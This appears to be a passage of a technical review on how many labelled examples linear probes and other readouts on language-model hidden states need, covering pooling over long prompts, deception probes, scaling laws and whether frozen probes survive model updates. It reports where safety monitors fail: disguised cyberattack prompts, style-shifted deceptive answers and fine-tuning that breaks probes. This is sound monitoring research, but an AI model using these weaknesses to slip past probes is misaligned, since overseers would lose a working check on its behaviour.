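Suppose an answer scores −40, −38, −30 and −20 at four successive layers and −18 at the output (invented numbers). The four layer scores have a mean of −32, a maximum of −20, a minimum of −40, a standard deviation of 7.9 and a slope of 6.8. The rescaled features, in the order of step 3 with the output score last, are 0.83, 0.58, 1, 0, 0.02 and 0.54.

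The standard deviation always becomes 0 because it is the largest feature. Log-probabilities are never positive, the standard deviation is never negative, and the slope can't exceed it over four or more layers. The minimum becomes 1 unless the output score is lower. The classifier therefore usually has only four informative inputs, and its seven parameters act more like five.

To find out how many labelled questions this takes, *CHAIR* trained the classifier on 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 questions drawn at random from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on the rest. It made 50 draws of each size and measured MC1, the share of questions for which a true answer gets the highest score. With very few questions, a sizeable group of trials scored well below the model's ordinary ranking. With 15 or 20, the median gain was about 0.06 and the middle half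 of the trials was entirely above the ordinary ranking, so at least three quarters of the draws helped. An unlucky draw could still fail to help.

Fifteen questions also give more than 15 labels, because each has several true and false answers. One of the questions that *CHAIR* plots has six answers, so 15 like it would give 90 labelled answers, or about 13 per parameter.

| Model | Test | Ordinary ranking | CHAIR |
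|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA, MC1 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TruthfulQA, MC1 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU, accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MMLU, accuracy | 0.59 | 0.60 |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain disappeared when the prompt included one solved example. The classifier transferred well from MMLU to TruthfulQA, where it raised Llama's MC1 by 0.09. Training on TruthfulQA raised Llama's MMLU accuracy by only 0.02 and did not raise Mistral's. The size of Llama's gain on MMLU is uncertain, because training on MMLU raised accuracy by 0.11 in the transfer test but by 0.03 in the main comparison.

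*CHAIR* attributes its low data needs to its small number of parameters. This is plausible, but the experiments cover only two models of seven to eight billion parameters and don't include a linear head on the full hidden state. In other work, linear heads on the full hidden state have needed similarly few examples. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained penalised linear heads with 769 to 4,097 parameters to detect unsafe messages and prompt injections (attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions). The heads outperformed models built for these tasks after 5 to 15 training examples, and outperformed GPT-4o after 15 to 75.

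The tasks differ, and the unsafe-message task may have been too easy because Sawtell and colleagues took the safe messages from one collection and the unsafe ones from another. A head could therefore tell them apart partly by style. The prompt-injection data came from a single collection, and the heads needed 55 to 75 examples to outperform GPT-4o on it.

### Probes on sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained on unlabelled text, that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If one feature responds to threats, a classifier for violent content needs to learn little more than a weight for that feature.

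In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a dictionary of about 512,000 features on hidden states of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of text and then 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. For each task, they took the highest value of each feature across the tokens, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression. They compared this with a linear head on the last token's hidden state. A third design, prompted probing, added a question about the passage, such as whether it contained violence, before fitting the same kind of head.

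Both the sparse features and the added question improved on the ordinary head for harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labels, although its head had as many parameters as the ordinary one. Combining the two brought little further improvement.

On film reviews, however, the sparse-feature probe did worse than the ordinary head when there were few labels. Using only the last token's features removed most of this gap, probably because most of the information about sentiment sits in that token and taking the maximum over all tokens mainly adds noise. The sparse-feature probe also transferred less reliably to different kinds of text, such as other languages after training on English. In two of four such tests, it did worse than an ordinary head that was equally accurate on familiar text.

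Tillman and Mossing also asked GPT-4o directly and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes", which is label-word scoring without labelled examples. This was a strong baseline, but all three kinds of probe could beat it with enough training data, by a wide margin for false answers.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found less benefit from sparse features in a broader test. It varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and used a validation set to choose the best classifier for each task. Adding sparse-feature probes to the choices did not improve average performance with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

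Studies disagree about sparse features partly because they compare them with different baselines. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the apparent advantage of sparse features pooled over all tokens shrank when *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* let ordinary probes combine tokens too, through attention. A head that reads only the last token is at a disadvantage if the evidence appears early in a long text, whatever kind of features it uses. The survey cautions that this doesn't explain every difference between the studies.

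### Reading every token and layer

Larger readouts use the hidden states of every token at every layer. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached three such readouts to a frozen Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has a width of 3,072. Each readout combines the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers, and passes the result to a linear head.

The simplest method takes the mean or maximum of the hidden states, so only the head's roughly 3,000 parameters are trainable. The second, a scoring gate, computes tanh(w · h) for each hidden state h and turns these scores into weights with a softmax. It uses a separate w for each layer and one more for combining layers, which comes to about 100,000 parameters. The third is a self-attention block like those in the language model itself, with 35 million parameters in the main version.

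| Task | Mean or maximum | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts, F1 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| Toxic prompts, trained on other data, F1 | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Harmful prompts, F1 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), accuracy | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Six emotions, accuracy | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

The largest readout did best on every task, including the one whose training data came from a different source, where overfitting should have hurt it most. On SST-2, it had about 7,000 examples and about 5,000 trainable weights for each example.

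The gate can give one token at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, because tanh lies between −1 and 1. In a text of 500 tokens, a single informative token gets at most 1.5% of the total weight, compared with 0.2% in a plain average. This limit may be one reason self-attention, which doesn't have it, did better.

The comparison doesn't include a linear head on the best single layer, which is what most developers would use. The closest method to that is SentriLlama, which cuts the same model off at a selected layer and trains a small classifier there. Meyoyan and Del Corro cite earlier results in which it reached 95.9% on SST-2, slightly above the self-attention readout, but only 82.2% on emotion classification. Choosing a good layer seems to be enough for simple sentiment. The larger readout may be more useful when a task has many classes or the evidence is spread out, as with toxic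 prompts, where the gate's weights were spread over layers 17 to 28.

Beyond a certain size, extra parameters brought no benefit. Meyoyan and Del Corro varied the self-attention readout from 18 to 283 million parameters, and F1 on toxic prompts stayed between 82.8 and 84.5 with no clear trend. On SST-2, the largest version averaged 89.9% accuracy and varied widely between runs, while the version with 35 million parameters was consistently around 95.4%. The largest version's AUROC was 0.99, so it ranked the reviews almost perfectly and its errors came from the placement of the classification threshold.

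All of these data sets had at least 7,000 examples, and Meyoyan and Del Corro say it is unclear how few would be enough. They also tried about 100 settings per data set and chose among them using validation labels that a developer with 50 examples wouldn't have.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the hidden states themselves. It freezes each large weight matrix M and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses M + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, B and A have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in M. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), a paper on judging the novelty of research ideas, uses rank 16 for all seven large matrices in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this would train about 42 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as a linear head that outputs one score.

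Even so, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, doesn't always need a large data set. Sawtell and colleagues cite work by Mozes and colleagues, who used it to build accurate classifiers for offensive dialogue and toxic comments from as few as 80 examples.

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) makes the most direct comparison at equal data. It tests classifiers that a language model writes and software fits in closed form to the output of a frozen encoder. The table shows their average lead over fine-tuning, in percentage points, across 10 or 11 data sets.

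| Labels | Against full fine-tuning | Against LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | +0.56 | +0.35 |
| 2,048 | +0.34 | +0.42 |
| 8,192 | +0.34 | +0.36 |

The frozen encoder's lead over LoRA hardly changed as labels increased, though it should have shrunk if extra parameters were a handicap mainly when labels are scarce. The differences are small, and against a third method, which the paper calls PFT, they were below 0.1 points at every size. These were development data sets, which may favour the new classifiers. In two further comparisons with LoRA on six data sets each, the average leads were 1.13 and 0.21 points, but both 90% intervals included zero. The classifiers aren't ordinary linear heads, so this is only indirect evidence about linear heads.

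For content moderation, Tillman and Mossing mention informally that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly exceeded their best probes. That model was trained on a different, larger data set, so the extra labels may have mattered more than the extra trainable weights.

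## What larger and newer models change for the linear head

The fourth premise of the argument from parameter count is that newer language models have larger hidden states. This was broadly true for several years, but many recent models have hidden states no larger than those of much smaller, older models. Newer models also have more layers, accept far longer inputs and may represent some concepts in more complicated ways. Long inputs cause the most trouble for a linear head, and the main remedy is a better pooling rule. Heads trained from scratch usually work better on larger models, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that they also need fewer labels, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

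### Width no longer tracks size

A language model's width d grows much more slowly than its parameter count. Most of the weights sit in matrices whose sides are proportional to d, so the parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times d². Doubling both the width and the number of layers gives about eight times as many parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 4.7 times as wide, based on the dimensions listed in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026).

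Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the link between parameter count and d. Each layer contains many alternative versions of one of its blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can add experts, and therefore parameters, without changing d. Apart from the Gemma rows, the figures in the table come from the models' published configurations and technical reports.

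| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 2019 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 175 | 96 | 12,288 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 126 | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 61 | 7,168 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1,152 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27 | 27 | 62 | 5,376 |
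| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30 | 3 | 48 | 2,048 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 | 5 | 36 | 2,880 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 61 | 7,168 |

Larger models have wider hidden states only within families of ordinary (dense) models, and not always even there. A head with one score would have 12,289 parameters on GPT-3 but only 7,169 on Kimi K2, which came out five years later and is almost six times as large. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than Llama-3.1-8B but half as wide. The table stops at 2025, and developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose their widths.

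In the two-cloud model, a larger d doesn't raise data needs if the classes also move far enough apart. When examples are scarce, the number needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to d/|m|⁴. Hidden states in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models range from 896 entries at 0.5 billion parameters to 8,192 at 72 billion. |m| would have to grow by 74% from the smallest model to the largest to offset the extra width.

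### More layers to choose from

A developer who tries a head at every layer is more likely to be misled by luck in a deeper model. Suppose every head is really 80% accurate, and the developer picks the one with the best accuracy on 50 validation texts. If the layers made independent errors, the chosen head would score about 89% on average in a 12-layer model and 92% in a 62-layer model, but its accuracy on new texts would still be 80%.

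Real layers share much of their information and make similar mistakes, so the bias from picking the best layer is smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this bias for probes that predict properties of the letters in a word. It split the words into three groups, picked the layer for each group that did best on the other two, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best layer in hindsight. Choosing the layer in hindsight raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. An earlier version probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates. The final version used twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, and the bias showed no consistent increase with depth. The bias could be larger for a developer with only a few dozen validation texts.

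A more serious risk is that many layers look equally good on the validation data but behave very differently elsewhere. In Kumar's experiments on Gemma 3, the models answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers, and a linear head on the last token classified the answers as one or the other. On the 27B model, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61 out of 62. The head at layer 27 had an AUROC of almost 1 on ordinary answers. When the prompt also asked for a style, such as that of a pirate or a poet, the AUROC averaged 0.485 over eight styles, slightly worse than chance.

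In a later experiment, Kumar used layer 34 instead, and a head trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.92 over the same eight styles. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer change. However, the 4B model's average also rose between the experiments, from 0.76 to 0.91, and Kumar mentions no layer change for that model, so something else may have differed too.

In the study's first experiment, the 27B model was the least robust of four sizes. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused this, because adding four of the styles to the training set raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.983. But the head at layer 34 reached 0.921 on those other four styles without the extra data, about the same as on the 4B model. A developer who expects varied inputs should therefore choose the layer on varied validation texts, because a poor choice of layer may look like a weakness of larger models.

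### Short signals in long texts

Context windows have grown from 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 to about a million in Gemini 2.5, and reasoning models can generate thousands of tokens before their final answer. A linear head that scores every token needs a rule for pooling those scores that still works at these lengths.

If five tokens in a text of 10,000 carry the evidence, and each scores 10 points higher than a harmless token would, mean pooling raises the score for the whole text by only 0.005. Taking the maximum preserves all 10 points, but a single harmless token with a high score can then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold and tokens are independent, 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%, of harmless texts of this length will be flagged. To flag only 1% of them, the rate per token would have to be about one in a million, or one in 100 million for texts of a million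 tokens. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, so the real share of false alarms is lower, but it still rises with length.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind handled this problem. Its probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. To create long test prompts, the researchers placed short requests before, after or inside large amounts of related open-source code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained all but one of the probes in the table below only on shorter prompts.

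The designs differ mainly in how they combine tokens:

- Mean pooling averages the linear scores of all tokens.
- The moving-average design trains a linear head with mean pooling. When it reads a new text, it keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and returns the highest value.
- Attention first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, then averages the token scores with learned weights.
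- MultiMax uses a similar network but computes several scores per token, takes the highest value of each across the text and adds them up.
- Rolling attention computes attention-weighted averages in windows of ten tokens and returns the highest.

The last column is a weighted average of error rates over nine test sets. It gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

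| Design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

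The linear heads in the first two rows were trained the same way and differ only in the pooling rule used at test time, yet the share of missed attacks drops from 99.1% in the first row to 1.7% in the second. The head had learned to recognise attacks, but averaging over a very long text hid them. Training on more short labelled texts would not have solved this. Changing the pooling rule also caused many more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

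Training on long prompts also worked, but it increased the cost of training 22-fold. At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per entry, one layer's hidden states for a million-token text take up about 8 gigabytes, so the training set no longer fits in the processors' memory. Rolling attention, which has far more parameters than a linear head, did almost as well without any long training prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments, although several of the best designs were too close to rank reliably.

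No pooling rule worked in every case. Rolling attention missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked directly. The study also covers only one kind of misuse.

Pooling may not be necessary when the relevant information has already reached the last token. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise when a model, in two cases one trained for reasoning, was arguing for a wrong answer. Combining tokens gave worse results than reading only the last one. But their texts were arguments about a single question, so there was much less to summarise in the last token than in Kramár and colleagues' long prompts.

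### Concepts that occupy several directions

A linear head has a single weight vector for each score, but that vector can combine any number of directions in the space of hidden states, just as it combines thousands of weak entries in the two-cloud model. A concept that involves several directions is therefore a problem only when no flat boundary separates the classes. For example, suppose the hidden states for the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle. A straight line could separate the weekend from the working days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

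Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, cite work by Engels and colleagues as evidence that some features lack a simple linear structure. They therefore extend the linear head with products of entries. With pairs only, the score is

b + w · h + λ₁(u₁ · h)² + … + λ_R(u_R · h)²

Each u is a learned vector of the same width as h, and each λ is a learned number. At d = 4,096, the formula adds only R × 4,097 weights to the linear head, while giving every pair of entries its own weight would add 8.4 million. Higher powers work in the same way. Training fits the linear part first, then freezes it and fits the next term, so a monitor can stop after the linear part when that part already gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

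Oldfield and colleagues tested this method on harmful prompts with four models of up to 30 billion parameters. It improved accuracy over a linear head by up to 10% on some models and categories of harm, but the average gain was smaller. The data set had 86,800 labelled prompts for training and validation. The result shows that a linear head can miss useful structure, but not that larger models have more of it.

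Kumar argues that deception can't be a single direction. The evidence comes from heads that use only the k directions in which the hidden states varied most. The table gives the AUROC of these heads.

| Directions | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first row doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the direction with the most variance is not the one that best separates honest from deceptive answers. However many directions a linear head uses, it combines them into one weight vector, and Kumar's heads on the full hidden state reached at least 0.998. A small neural network did no better. The table is more useful as evidence about data needs, since ten directions were enough at every size, even though the largest model's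 hidden states were almost five times as wide as the smallest model's.

The heads failed on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. When Kumar trained on one of three data sets and tested on another, the average AUROC was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest. These averages rise slightly before dropping at 27B, although Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. A developer would need training examples of each kind at all four sizes.

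Boxo and colleagues looked for additional directions by training a linear head, removing its direction from the hidden states, training another head on what was left, and repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in a Qwen model with three billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. Having more directions helps linear heads because they can combine partly independent evidence from each one.

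### Accuracy of freshly trained heads

Most comparisons that train a new head for each model find that the head is more accurate on larger models. In the study by Boxo and colleagues, accuracy at detecting deception was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% at seven billion or more. It exceeded 90% for the larger of the two reasoning models. Part of this gain may come from the data, because the heads for larger models probably had cleaner examples to learn from. Each model wrote its own arguments, and the larger ones were better at following the instruction to deceive. A separate check classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

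Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same sentences. They compared Llama models with one and eight billion parameters, and Gemma models with two and nine billion, on grammar tests in six languages other than English. The larger model had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. The average gain was 0.04 for Llama and 0.08 for Gemma.

Probe performance doesn't always keep improving as models get larger. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes had to recover a pairing set up in the prompt. On the open Pythia models, they were near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters. From one billion upwards, accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 and varied little with size. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found that larger models generally gave better proficiency ratings when training and test essays came from the same collections,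 but the difference between their four- and eight-billion-parameter models was significant at only one of the layers they tested. In Kumar's experiment, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, which left almost no room for improvement.

Wu and Wei, of the University of Washington and Anthropic, designed their data to avoid such a ceiling. They built six data sets, each with up to a million labelled training examples. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, one statement says that a person served in the United States Army, and the other says the Marine Corps. The other data sets cover agreement with a user's false claims, violations of a stated policy, harmful requests, and harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks or in documents. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and one million labels, and measured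 probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC.

For true and false statements on Qwen2.5, the lowest error that a probe could reach followed a power law:

floor = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of the model's size lowered the error floor by about 14%. Adding labels moved the error from 0.5 towards that floor, and getting halfway took about 3,400/√N labels, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The table gives the AUROC that these two formulas predict.

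| Labels | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.6 billion | 72.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A probe on the largest model does as well with 1,000 labels as a probe on the smallest does with a million. The formulas differ from the measurements by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at most, so single entries are approximate. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, it took 8,200 labels to get halfway on the smallest model and 240 on the largest, a bigger difference than the formula implies.

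These counts are much higher than in most of the earlier learning curves because the paired examples remove the easy cues. The test statements also cover different relations from the training statements, so a probe trained on statements about birthplaces might be tested on statements about political parties. By contrast, on many publicly available safety data sets, a head on Qwen2.5-7B was close to its best AUROC with 32 labels.

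The formulas describe a probe that reads every token at every layer, but Wu and Wei also tested an ordinary linear head on the last token of one layer. Its floor followed the same kind of power law, and the number of labels it needed to get halfway also fell with the square root of model size, though its curve was more gradual. This agrees with the learning curves on four backbones, where the wider models did not need more labels overall.

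The parameter count was a better guide to how many labels a probe needs when comparing the two probes on the same model. At seven billion model parameters, the linear head had 3,584 weights and the larger probe had 100,352, and the linear head approached its floor with fewer labels in every family. On Qwen2.5-32B, the linear head was better below about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe was better above that. But the two probes also read different tokens and layers, so the number of weights may not fully explain these differences.

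Linear heads may classify true and false statements better on larger models because those models have learned more facts. No head can recognise a false claim about an obscure soldier if the model never learned where he served. But this can't explain all the gains, because error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, including those for recognising harmful requests, which takes little specialised knowledge.

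Newer models also did well, even after accounting for size. On true and false statements, the constant that is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 was only 400 for Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026. At equal size, a probe on the newer family would get halfway to its own floor with about an eighth as many labels. Post-training lowered the linear head's error at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B were only about 0.005 worse than the trend for Qwen3.5 base models.

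Five mixture-of-experts models gave results like those of dense models with more parameters than a mixture-of-experts model uses per token but fewer than it has in total. The equivalent dense size was closer to the total. This suits a linear head, because the hidden states are as easy to read as those of a fairly large dense model but no wider than those of a small one.

A developer can sometimes switch to a larger model instead of collecting more labels. Wu and Wei's formulas, fitted to the smaller Qwen2.5 models, predict that the larger probe needs 14,900 labels on the 7B model and 7,230 on the 14B model to reach an AUROC of 0.87 on true and false statements. Parameter count alone would suggest that the probe needs more labels on the 14B model, because that model's hidden states have 5,120 entries, compared with 3,584 for the 7B model.

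## Reusing a trained head after its model is updated

A developer can update a language model without changing its width or number of layers. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, fine-tuning adjusts them on new data, and a new release often keeps the old dimensions. A head trained on the old model will still run on the new one and return scores. But the update has changed the hidden states, so the scores may no longer mean the same thing.

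In the studies so far, quantisation has done little harm to frozen heads. After fine-tuning or a new release, many heads still rank texts about as well as before, while others get much worse. The threshold is less dependable than the ranking. One update raised a head's false-positive rate from 1% to 15% while its AUROC fell by less than 0.01. Developers can often repair both the ranking and the threshold without new labels.

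### Three ways a frozen head can fail

After an update, the model computes a new hidden state h′ for the same text, and the frozen head returns w · h′ + b. This score can be wrong because the classes now differ along a different direction, because all the scores have shifted, or because the model no longer represents the difference between the classes.

The class direction runs from the average hidden state of one class to that of the other. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the cost of turning it. Suppose that the scores in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and let s be the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one then has mean s and standard deviation √2, so

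AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

If the class direction turns away from the head's weights by an angle θ and nothing else changes, s shrinks to s × cos θ.

| Turn | cos θ | AUROC, if 0.900 before | AUROC, if 0.990 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.890 | 0.987 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.853 | 0.972 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.878 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A moderate turn costs little because cos θ falls slowly at first.

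An update can also add the same amount to every score. This leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, but the old threshold no longer flags the same share of texts. For example, if harmless texts have Gaussian scores, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If all scores then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the head flags 15% of harmless texts.

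The worst case is a lost signal, because no adjustment to the head can recover information that the hidden states no longer contain. To check for this, the developer runs the original labelled texts through the updated model and trains a new head on the resulting hidden states. If the new head fails too, the signal is gone, or at least no linear head can find it. If the new head works but the frozen one ranks texts badly, the class direction has turned. If the frozen head ranks texts well but flags too many or too few harmless ones, the scores have shifted. An update can cause several of these problems at once.

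### Quantisation and fine-tuning compared

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied routine updates to two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained linear heads to recognise four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether a lot is at stake, whether it contains personal information, and whether it is unsafe or only sounds unsafe. The examples for the last came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?".

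Each head took as input the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one of six layers, and Duan trained it on five overlapping samples of up to about 600 prompts. There were nine updates to the Gemma model and twelve to the Qwen model, which gave 2,520 tests of a frozen head.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
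| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and hidden states | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve the model's output, and Duan suggests that this also leaves the hidden states nearly unchanged. The two LoRA rows are almost identical because merging an adapter into the weights changes how the software applies it but not what the model computes.

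QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Duan calls it the most damaging update, but compares a QLoRA adapter trained only for safe behaviour with an average over LoRA adapters trained for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information. The extra damage could therefore come from the training data rather than the quantised base.

The tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the five heads trained for the same property and layer usually succeed or fail together, and there were only two models, with seven fine-tuned versions of each. Still, the difference between quantisation and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is too large to be explained by the small number of independent tests.

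The heads for different properties differed almost as much as the updates did.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe or only sounds unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

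A third of these tests involved quantisation, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the heads for personal information lost 0.05 or more, compared with at most 12% of the XSTest heads.

Part of this difference comes from the heads' starting AUROC. The heads that started highest lost the least, and by the formula above, lowering AUROC by 0.05 requires a turn of about 50° from 0.993 but only 36° from 0.848. The content of the fine-tuning also seems to matter. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to remove personal information from text, which probably changed the hidden states that those heads depend on. Similarly, the heads for harmful prompts lost only 0.017 after the privacy training but did much worse after safety training. The XSTest heads are an exception, since safety training hardly affected them.

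Duan retrained heads in 42 cases, and the new heads recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So the fine-tuned models still represented these properties, but in directions the frozen heads no longer matched.

A developer with many heads may want to know which to check first. Duan trained predictors to estimate the change in AUROC from facts available before the update, such as the layer, the head's original accuracy and the distance between the classes. For a type of update not seen in training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen language model, the advantage over such a table was only 0.03.

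### Large turns with little loss of accuracy

Tsatsos studied much larger updates and found almost no loss. Tsatsos used XSTest to train a head on each of four base models, which had learned only to predict text, then applied each head unchanged to two successors of that base model. These were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples produced with the help of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The table shows how much the frozen head's AUROC changed on types of prompt not seen in training, and the angle by which the class direction turned.

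| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change | Turn | Chat: change | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

AUROC fell less than the table of angles predicts for a 35° turn, which is a drop from 0.90 to about 0.85. There seem to be two reasons. The first is that the successor models separated the classes better. A new head on the distilled Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.908 for the original head on the base model, and the frozen head also benefited from this better separation. A 35° turn implies keeping 82% of the new model's separation, which would give an AUROC of 0.886, only 0.022 below the original head's.

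The frozen head also did slightly better than the angle implies, reaching 0.897 on this model. Across the four distilled models, frozen heads kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, while the angles predicted 82% to 86%. A head's weights don't point exactly along the class direction, and part of the turn may have been at right angles to the weights, which doesn't affect the score. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, and it did not appear consistently in the chat models.

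Distillation also turned 38 other directions by similar amounts, so the turn was not specific to safety. Tsatsos built these directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The angle of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC, so measuring it is a poor substitute for testing the head.

These results don't rule out moderate losses. The 95% intervals for the distilled models extended to a loss of 0.045, and they are too narrow because the training sets overlapped. Tsatsos also tested the heads on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, but the original heads had scored only 0.67 to 0.84 on it, so their scores had less room to fall.

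### Why the two studies differ

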